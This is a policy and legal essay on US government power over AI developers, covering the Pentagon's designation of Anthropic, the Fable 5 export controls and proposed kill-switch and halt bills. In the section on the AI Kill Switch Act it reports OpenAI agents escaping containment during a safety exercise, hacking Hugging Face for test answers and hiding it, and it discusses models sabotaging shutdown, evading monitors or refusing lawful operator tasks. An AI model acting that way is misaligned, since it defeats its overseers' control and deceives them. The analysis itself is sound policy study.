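A sunset clause would force Congress to reconsider the power regularly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, the 2018 statute has no expiry date, unlike its predecessors. But according to ACUS, when an earlier statute expired in 1990, the president kept the controls going under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. A sunset clause would therefore achieve little unless Congress also barred the president from using that Act to continue the controls, and an accidental lapse could let dangerous exports through.

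The simplest reform would be to extend the ban on licence fees to any payment, tariff or revenue share tied to a licence. Congress could also require BIS to state what has changed about the threat whenever it lifts or suspends a control. The government could still block dangerous sales, since blocking a sale brings in no payment, and it could easily explain lifting a control if the threat had really changed. The reforms would mainly hinder a president who wanted to sell permission to export or trade it for concessions such as supplies of magnets.

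## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk

Anthropic sued when the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk in March 2026, and the government had to file its records. The case is therefore one of the few AI disputes in which anyone can compare a security claim with the government's own papers. Nvidia did not sue over the government's demand for a share of its chip revenue, so outsiders have seen little of how officials reached that decision.

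### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, since 2024. Most of the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) are undisputed. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for the public and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and fire without a human decision.

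In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such weapons, and that lawmakers had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the Trump administration's title for the defence secretary), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon AI contract. According to Fox News, a Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement. The two sides were therefore arguing mainly about who would set the limits.

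Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply goods for national defence, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

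### The orders of 27 February and 3 March

On 27 February, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, though he gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk and announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

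On Monday, 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, produced a four-page memorandum explaining why Anthropic was a risk. Hegseth signed the formal designation on Tuesday, and Anthropic received it the next day. Later that week the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. It sued on 9 March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked Trump's directive, Hegseth's directive and the formal designation while the case went on. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent the Pentagon from lawfully moving to another supplier.

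### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Congress wrote the first in 2010 because it feared that foreign agents could tamper with military computer systems through their suppliers. The second dates from 2018 and also covers civilian agencies. Both require an official to find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

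| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a national security system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating an information technology product |
| Procedure | The secretary must tell Congress which milder measures he considered | The supplier must get notice and a chance to respond first, unless the matter is urgent |
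| Where a supplier can sue | Federal trial courts | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Won on 27 August 2026 | Lost on 25 September 2026 |

Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sole authority to hear challenges under § 4713. Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases, and Lin's injunction could not lift the exclusion under § 4713. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend that exclusion while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges, who weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's AI supply in wartime. The United States had been at war with Iran since the day after Hegseth's announcement.

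### How Lin inferred a pretext

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She held that the designation was "arbitrary and capricious", the American legal term for a decision made without a proper reason, and that the stated reasons appeared to be pretexts. She relied on the Supreme Court's ruling in the census case that agencies must give genuine justifications. Lin had to infer the motive from the timing of the documents, the changes in the government's story and its conduct towards Anthropic, whereas the match manufacturers of the 1870s had a minister's signed instructions to prove their case.

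Michael wrote his memorandum after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The Pentagon had recorded no supply chain concern about Anthropic in the years it had used Claude. All but one of the papers supporting the designation were dated 2 or 3 March or came from officials who wrote them for the lawsuit. The exception, a contractor's background report dated two days after Hegseth's ultimatum, contained no evidence of the alleged risks. The government replied that an official may prefer an outcome before studying it, and the Supreme Court had accepted this in a 2022 case. But the agency in that case spent six weeks reconsidering its decision, while Michael produced his reasons in one business day.

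Pentagon rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before a designation. Michael made the assessment instead, although his office handled research and engineering and he was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. He said his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganisation, but nobody had amended the rules.

Michael mainly claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" and that the model might contain backdoors. On 17 March he repeated that Anthropic might shut off the military's access. Anthropic gave evidence that it hands over a finished model that does not change after installation. The company cannot see what the military asks Claude, alter the installed model or switch it off, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. Michael left the claim out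 of his next statement, a week later. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that access to the installed model was "not DoW's true concern" and that Anthropic might instead secretly "poison" a future version. They conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to examine, but argued that the Pentagon could not trust the company.

Michael may have made an honest mistake, since many software suppliers can change their products remotely. But the Pentagon's staff knew how they had installed and tested Claude, and he could have asked them before he called it a threat. The government kept the designation after abandoning its main reason for it and found another reason, which suggests that the decision did not depend on the first.

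Lin also thought the government had not acted as if it feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, which would be reckless if he thought the company might tamper with it. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for cyber defence, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. Lin treated Michael's email as further evidence of pretext, but said she would have reached the same conclusion from the official file alone.

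The threat to compel supply and the contract talks are strong evidence that the Pentagon did not fear sabotage, but much weaker evidence that it did not fear Claude or Anthropic refusing a lawful military task. An official who feared refusal could reasonably want to force or persuade Anthropic to drop its restrictions, or to replace Claude. Michael complained in his memorandum that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto". The sabotage claim was therefore most likely a pretext, but the Pentagon may have had a real security concern. Lin's answer to that concern was that § 3252 deals with covert attacks, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly.

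Hegseth asserted that no milder measures were reasonably available, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered them, and Hegseth did not discuss any in his letters to Congress. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

Unlike the Supreme Court in the census case, Lin also identified what she thought was the real motive. She concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. Michael had written that the risk increased as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", a factor that is out of place in a technical assessment. Once Lin found that Anthropic's speech had been a substantial motive, the government had to show that it would have acted the same way without that speech, and she ruled that it had not done so.

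### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September, two of the three judges on a D.C. Circuit panel, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion under § 4713. Katsas wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk that the law covers. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude. Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users, and a recent dispute over Claude's use in a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

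Lin had given similar incidents little weight. The refusals she examined occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation concerned an Anthropic executive's comment to a Pentagon software supplier. Before the February orders, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use. These facts make sabotage look unlikely, but they do not show whether Claude might refuse a soldier's request.

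The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that the risk depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, quotes this as the central passage. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow. Under those definitions, a supplier can pose a supply chain risk by openly restricting its product, even if it has no wish to harm the United States. The majority also said that courts owe the Pentagon more deference when a decision involves national security assessments.

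When it dealt with free speech, the majority did consider the government's motive, and it concluded that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term, not its speech, had caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published a January essay calling for limits on AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the term. The majority added that rhetoric like Hegseth's "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether an official action is lawful.

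Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same dates. The two restrictions had been in force for two years without concerning the Pentagon, which first raised a supply chain risk after the dispute became public. The order of events cannot show which conclusion is right, because Amodei refused the term and criticised the Pentagon's position in the same public statement.

Hegseth's ultimatum is better evidence. Two days before Amodei's statement, he threatened to impose the designation if Anthropic did not accept the contract term, so Anthropic could apparently have avoided it by signing. This supports the majority's view of the cause. It also weakens the sabotage claim further, because signing the contract would not prevent sabotage. Even if Hegseth was not punishing criticism, he was using a security designation to win a contract negotiation.

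### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, in dissent, thought that Congress wrote § 4713 to stop "nefarious actors" who commit subversive acts by deception. The wording gives her some support, because sabotage and malicious tampering both involve bad intent, and "otherwise manipulate" naturally reads the same way. The majority could reply that the same list includes extracting data, which a company might do openly for commercial reasons.

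Henderson's warning about the consequences is harder to answer. She wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor willing to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Software licences routinely limit what customers may do, so a secretary could threaten many suppliers with exclusion during an ordinary contract dispute. Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the meaning of the statute alone, so she did not address free speech.

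*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it was worried about. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also says Hegseth denied it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The majority had ruled that the Pentagon notified Anthropic promptly and then gave it a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion.

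As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would, based on three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

### The Pentagon's strongest argument

Even without a risk of sabotage, the Pentagon has a good argument that an army cannot rely on a tool if its supplier can restrict lawful operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the company's two restrictions. An officer under attack may not have time to call. Voters can also hold a president responsible for a war, but they cannot remove the executives of an AI company.

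The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its fellow Joel Thayer agreed with Lin that officials must not be able to end judicial review by invoking national security. But he argued that a company cannot expect to benefit from a place in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

"Veto" overstates what Anthropic could do. It could not technically enforce the contract terms on an installed model, and Amodei had said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But Claude's behavior also depends on its training, so it might decline a task without anyone at Anthropic knowing. The two judges in the majority were concerned about this at the hearing in May. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*,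 Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

The same is true of every frontier model, as the government conceded, so it cannot explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic. The contractual restrictions did set Anthropic apart and gave the Pentagon a good reason to buy from someone else. Hegseth told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

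### Declining to buy and punishing the supplier

Nobody in either case claimed that the Pentagon had to keep buying Claude. Lin wrote that it could choose whichever AI supplier it liked. If the Pentagon had simply ended the contract, Anthropic would have lost up to $200 million but could have kept selling to everyone else.

The next step, keeping Claude out of contractors' work for the Pentagon, is also defensible. Contractors build Claude into products they sell to the military, so the Pentagon could still depend on Claude after it stopped buying from Anthropic. This is roughly the exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld. Lin objected that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memorandum, and that ordinary contracting rules give the government ways to deal with a risky subcontractor. Those rules also give the company more protection, so using them would have taken longer. But Trump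 had already allowed the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude, so it is hard to argue that there was no time to follow them.

Trump's order went much further and applied to agencies with no military role. The Treasury and the federal housing finance regulator were among those that stopped using Claude, even though a supplier's limits on autonomous weapons do not put a housing regulator at risk.

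Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" was even broader. Read literally, it would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The government's lawyers admitted that no statute authorised the ban and argued that the court should not read it literally. But Hegseth never withdrew it, and at the preliminary hearing the government's lawyer would not agree to an injunction against it. Law firms advised military contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

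The Pentagon's worry about restrictions on its operations was probably sincere, and it justified finding another supplier. It may also have justified removing Claude from contractors' military work. It could not justify the wider bans, which threatened Anthropic's business with customers unconnected to the armed forces. Those bans look like punishment for refusing the Pentagon's terms, criticising the government, or both.

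### Why the courts reached opposite results

The two courts reviewed different measures. Lin considered all of the government's actions together, including the two announced on social media, and the broadest of them had no legal basis. The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion from Pentagon work, which was the easiest part to defend. The wording of the statutes also mattered, because the one before Lin refers to an "adversary", a term that is hard to apply to an American company with a Top Secret clearance, while the one before the D.C. Circuit refers to "any person", which includes such a company.

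The two courts also assessed the evidence differently. In her section on arbitrary action, Lin asked whether the stated reason was the real one, so the hurried memorandum and changing explanations counted heavily against the government. The D.C. Circuit majority asked mainly whether the facts could support a finding of risk. A government with a real concern that also wants to punish a critic can therefore pass the majority's test but fail Lin's. On free speech, the majority required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion, while Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted anyway.

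Political sympathies may have played some part, since Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, while Joe Biden appointed Lin. But Henderson, who sided with Anthropic, is also a Republican appointee.

Both rulings could stand, because they concern different laws. If they do, a future secretary could avoid most of the limits that Lin found in § 3252 by relying on § 4713 alone. Anthropic's petition to the full D.C. Circuit therefore also matters to other suppliers, since judges in California cannot review an exclusion under § 4713.

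## Proposed government powers to license or halt AI development

Neither of the laws that Hegseth used against Anthropic lets the government keep a model from the public, but export control law gave the Trump administration a way to do so in June 2026. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on foreign use of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. A company that sells over the internet cannot easily tell foreign users from American ones, and Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone. The law professor Peter Swire told Scientific American that the administration's "real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included".

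According to Recorded Future's *The Shift*, the White House said that Fable had a critical vulnerability that Anthropic refused to fix. Dozens of security specialists responded that the reported jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) did not show hacking abilities unique to Fable.

If Swire is right, officials used an export rule to impose a domestic ban, but they may still have sincerely feared hacking. In *Locked Down*, the AI policy researcher Anton Leicht reports that the administration also told OpenAI to hold back a series of models, so Anthropic was not the only company affected. The administration accepted Fable's release once Anthropic had explained its classifiers, separate programs that screen out dangerous requests. Officials who only wanted to punish Anthropic would have had little reason to discuss classifiers.

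### A voluntary review before release

On 2 June, a week before Fable came out, President Trump signed an executive order with a much gentler approach. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, the order asked companies to let the government measure their models' hacking abilities and to give it access up to 30 days before a wider release. Participation was voluntary. Lawfare traces the order to warnings about Mythos, Anthropic's earlier cybersecurity model, and to pushback from people close to Silicon Valley. The administration changed course less than two weeks after the order.

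Tews (2026) asks in *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI?* whether the voluntary framework could become coercive in practice. It was probably already coercive after the Fable controls. Leicht thinks no sensible developer will now release a frontier model without asking first.

This comes close to a licence, which a company needs before it may act, whereas under a halt power the company may go ahead until the government orders it to stop. Licences are easier to abuse quietly, because an official can block a model by doing nothing, which leaves the company with no order to challenge in court. Leicht expects agencies to drag out their tests and return calls late when they dislike a model. The administration refused to publish its framework for these reviews, so outsiders cannot check whether it treats companies alike.

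### State laws

US states have mostly required disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It requires them to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, which will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

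None of the three laws creates a licence for AI models or a special power to stop a training run. In California and New York, the attorney general has to sue to collect a penalty, so a company can argue its case in court before it pays. An official with a grudge could use these laws to demand paperwork but would find it hard to shut a company down, as would an official who had discovered a truly dangerous model.

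### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed stronger powers. None of their bills had become law by early December 2026.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want the Department of Homeland Security to be able to shut down an AI model. Their bill gained attention from an incident at OpenAI. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to find the answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. In *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, Lieu says the government needs "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models".

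The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would give the power to the Commerce Department instead. It went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, 2026). In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the most sweeping proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

The table draws on the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) and *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an outline by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar.

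| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The homeland security secretary, through the head of the cybersecurity agency | The commerce secretary | A new cabinet-level AI agency |
| Grounds | A listed kind of incident has occurred | A present or impending catastrophic risk | The system matches or exceeds human abilities across many tasks, or could disempower humanity |
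| What the government can stop | Mainly models already in use | Development, release or internal use | All development and use of superintelligence, and other advanced development until there are rules |
| Time limit | None | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one | None for the ban; the pause ends once the agency is running and has clear rules |
| Review | The secretary reconsiders within five days, and the company can go to the D.C. Circuit | A quick hearing where the secretary must justify the order, then the federal courts in Washington | The sponsors' outline mentions none |

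The Kill Switch Act applies to incidents that have already happened, which are easier to verify than predictions. These include a model sabotaging an order to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or behaving in an unintended way that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force in the meantime. The request fails if the secretary does not answer within five days, so the secretary could reject it without giving a reason.

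The definition of an incident also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a safety exercise, so the company's lawyers could argue that the attack, though the best-known argument for a kill switch, would not have triggered the one in this bill. The government could reply that the agents' actions no longer counted as testing once they had left the test, but the bill does not settle the point.

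The FRONTIER Act lets the government act before the harm, which requires a judgement about the future. It limits that judgement with a definition. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

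- given help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or a user.

The FRONTIER Act covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. This prevents them from extending the power to small companies they dislike. But developers keep learning to get the same abilities from less computation, so a dangerous model could one day fall below the threshold.

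The Ban Act would be the hardest to apply predictably because its definition of superintelligence includes a system that can "easily be modified" to match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Reason magazine argued in November 2026 that the ban would criminalise AI that people already use. That is a fair reading of the definition, since current models match or beat most people at many written tasks. A regulator could apply it to almost any leading model. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty" and individuals up to 20 years in prison, so even a weak threat of enforcement would put pressure on them.

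Sanders and Casar could reply that a power that requires a finding about each model may come too late if people can no longer regulate AI once the first superintelligence exists. A ban on everyone is also harder to use against one critic than a halt order, provided the agency enforces it evenly. The open-ended pause is more troubling because the agency that benefits from it would also decide when its own rules were ready. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

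### Anthropic's proposals and the charge of capture

Anthropic has also been asking for regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He opposes a general pause, but his November outline would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

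The waiting period would be the hardest of these measures to abuse under a pretext, because it would not require a finding that a particular company was dangerous. Someone would still have to decide which models count as much stronger. With the power to block training, the risk of abuse depends far more on how Congress words the law.

A confidential draft bill shows the wording Anthropic had in mind for blocking a model's release or use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a threshold much like the FRONTIER Act's: a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would report such a risk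 within 72 hours. Laboratories could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's ideas were poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, often to shut out rivals.

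Anthropic stands to gain from some of this. Evaluators who want repeat business have a reason to please the laboratories that pay them, even if no payment depends on the result. Safety rules can also exclude a whole class of competitors. Leicht points out that users can train the safeguards out of a published model, so a rule requiring safeguards like Fable's would be close to a ban on publishing powerful models. Anthropic and other companies that sell access to closed models would then lose fewer customers to free ones.

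But the charge doesn't fit the FRONTIER Act's size thresholds well. The Act's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, thresholds that start-ups are unlikely to meet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, although established companies can share an interest in keeping newcomers out. In any case, a company's motives are a poor guide to whether its proposal is sound. Congress could accept the threshold in Anthropic's draft and make the companies pay for evaluators through a common fund.

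### Patel's warning

In March 2026, after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the best-known argument against government powers to license or halt AI development, *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. Patel accepts the main reason for regulation, which is that common rules would help because a developer that spends more on safety, or slows down so that people can supervise its models, falls behind rivals that do neither.

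Patel objects that the language of AI safety is too vague to put into a law, because "catastrophic risk", "autonomy risk" and "threats to national security" can mean whatever a government wants. Officials could call a model manipulative for telling users that the administration's tariffs are misguided, or a threat to national security for refusing to help with mass surveillance. They could even ban any model with its own sense of right and wrong, on the grounds that it might refuse an order and so poses an autonomy risk.

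Patel's best precedent for this comes from surveillance law. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress let the government collect records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The National Security Agency used that word to justify collecting records of nearly every American phone call, arguing that some might prove useful later. A secret court approved the programme for years. The vague wording was harmful because hardly anyone outside the government could contest its meaning. In 2015, an ordinary appeals court heard lawyers argue both sides and rejected the government's reading.

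The bills of 2026 are at least partly more precise than the phrases Patel attacks. The FRONTIER Act's definition requires dozens of casualties or $1 billion in damage, so an honest reader could not apply it to an opinion about tariffs. The bill also excludes risks from information that the public can already get elsewhere.

The Kill Switch Act gives Patel's fear more support. It counts a "loss-of-control scenario" as an incident, and the definition includes a model "behaving contrary to the instruction" of its developer or operator in a high-stakes setting. A model that the Pentagon runs and that refuses to pick a target would be disobeying its operator in an extremely high-stakes setting. The developer could answer that the bill covers only a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, and that it intended the refusal. Because the text says "or", the government could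 reply that the operator did not intend it. A sentence excluding refusals that a developer has built in and disclosed would fix this without protecting a model that had escaped control.

Patel argues that a government which has abused laws written for other purposes will abuse one written for AI. His example is the Pentagon's threat to use a procurement law and the Defense Production Act of 1950 against Anthropic. He thinks a special AI regulator would be even more tempting to abuse, because he expects AIs to do almost all work within 20 years, including the work of soldiers and police.

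This is good evidence of what the government is willing to do, but it weakens Patel's case against new legislation. If officials can coerce AI companies under a 1950 law, refusing to pass a new law in 2026 does not take that ability away. Patel also lists other kinds of leverage, such as permits for power stations and antitrust cases. A precise statute could leave officials with less discretion than they have now. For example, in Fable's withdrawal the government used export rules that have no 45-day limit and give the company no hearing at which the government must justify itself.

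That reply works only if the new law replaces the old powers. The FRONTIER Act would be the only law under which federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But they could avoid it by citing another reason, such as exports or supply chains, much as the president moved his tariffs to another law within hours of losing in the Supreme Court. To narrow the government's discretion, Congress would also have to bar officials from using the older laws to keep a model off the domestic market. Otherwise, Patel is right that the new power would just be added to the existing ones.

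He instead proposes banning specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and legally limiting what the government may do with AI. He compares this to the Industrial Revolution, when free countries regulated particular weapons but did not take over every factory. The limits on government would help regardless of what else Congress does, because they would make unlawful some of the orders a company might refuse.

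But a ban on harmful uses works only if there is a user to deter. Nobody at OpenAI had told its agents to break into Hugging Face, and the attack was over before anyone could have been punished. If a more capable model did something similar during training, the power to stop it would be more useful than a ban. Noahpinion asks the general question in *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* Patel has no complete answer, and admits that he does not know how to design a regulator that would not tempt a government to seize control.

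Patel expects many companies to compete at every level of the industry, so the government can always buy from someone else. He agrees that if a single company could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, leaving it in private hands would be unacceptable. His argument would therefore be much weaker if one laboratory pulled far ahead of the others.

Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) adds that Anthropic helped create its own problem. The company had argued that frontier AI was powerful enough to need controls like those on weapons, and the government then used this reasoning to argue that a private company should not control it. This is ironic, but misuse of a warning does not make it false. If Anthropic believed the danger was real, disclosing it made more sense than hiding it to prevent the Pentagon from citing the warning.

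### Security as a reason to concentrate power

Leicht shares many of Patel's fears but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks governments will take control of frontier AI regardless of what anyone writes, because some of the dangers are real and no state will let private companies hold such power unsupervised. In his account, the officials involved are reacting to one alarming event after another, not plotting, and they often go too far, partly retreat, and keep some of the new control each time.

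The executive order gives the NSA a central role in deciding which models matter for national security, and it gives the government access to those models before the public. Once the designations are classified, outside experts can no longer check them, and intelligence agencies can claim that only they know enough to make the decisions. The government could also use its own advanced models to monitor other developers and their chips, which could help preserve this arrangement.

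Much of this is prediction, and the record so far is mixed. Fable came back, and the government has called in outside help. Leicht notes that two independent research groups, Redwood Research and METR, were assigned to find out what had gone wrong at OpenAI. He wants more of this, because outside evaluators who are better at testing models than the NSA would undermine its claim to do the work alone. He also suggests stronger protection for whistleblowers and an investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after a plane crash but cannot regulate airlines.

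Leicht wants Congress to pass a modest law soon, and calls the FRONTIER Act the best available proposal. He admits that a bill that took longer might be better written, but expects the executive to have gathered much more power by the time it passed. Laws passed after a disaster also have a poor record. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which contained the phone-records provision, within seven weeks of the September 2001 attacks.

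Evaluators do not entirely remove the risk of government pressure. The FRONTIER Act requires them to be independent of the AI industry, but the Commerce Department would license them and could revoke their licences, for instance if new technology made their methods obsolete. An evaluator that repeatedly found a company safe when the commerce secretary disliked that company might fear that the department would use obsolete methods as a pretext to revoke its licence.

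Who would hold these powers also matters. *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Kristoffersen and Fidler, 2026) warns that "cybersecurity" can replace reasoning about hard policy choices. Of the bills it compares, Lieu's would give control to Homeland Security, the FRONTIER Act would give it to the Commerce Department with independent auditors, and Senator John Kennedy's kill-switch bill, which the Senate blocked in September, would give it to private companies. Obernolte and Trahan say that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

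The warning applies well to Fable. Calling the problem a vulnerability made it sound like a technical fault that someone only had to find and fix. But every model has weaknesses that a determined user can exploit. Whether Fable's were bad enough to justify withdrawing it depended on what rival models could do, how much its honest users would lose and who should make that decision. Cybersecurity expertise helps with the first of these questions and much less with the others. Still, "vulnerability" often describes a real danger, and an agency that understands hacking ought to have a say when a model is good at it.

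### An order to halt a training run

Suppose a company has publicly refused to let the police use its models to identify protesters. It is two months into a training run on 100,000 rented chips. During a routine check, the unfinished model escapes its test environment and copies files from another company's servers. The commerce secretary hears of this and orders the company to stop the run.

In the first case, the statute lets the secretary halt "any AI development that threatens national security". The secretary signs a one-sentence order and classifies the evidence. If the danger is real, the order works very well for the first few hours because it stops the run at once. But the company does not know what to fix, and its 100,000 idle chips cost it $4.8 million a day at $2 an hour each. When an official mentions that the department would be more comfortable if the company reconsidered its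 policy on the police, the company has a strong reason to agree. It could sue, but the escape did happen, and judges who ask only whether the facts could support a finding of risk would probably uphold the order.

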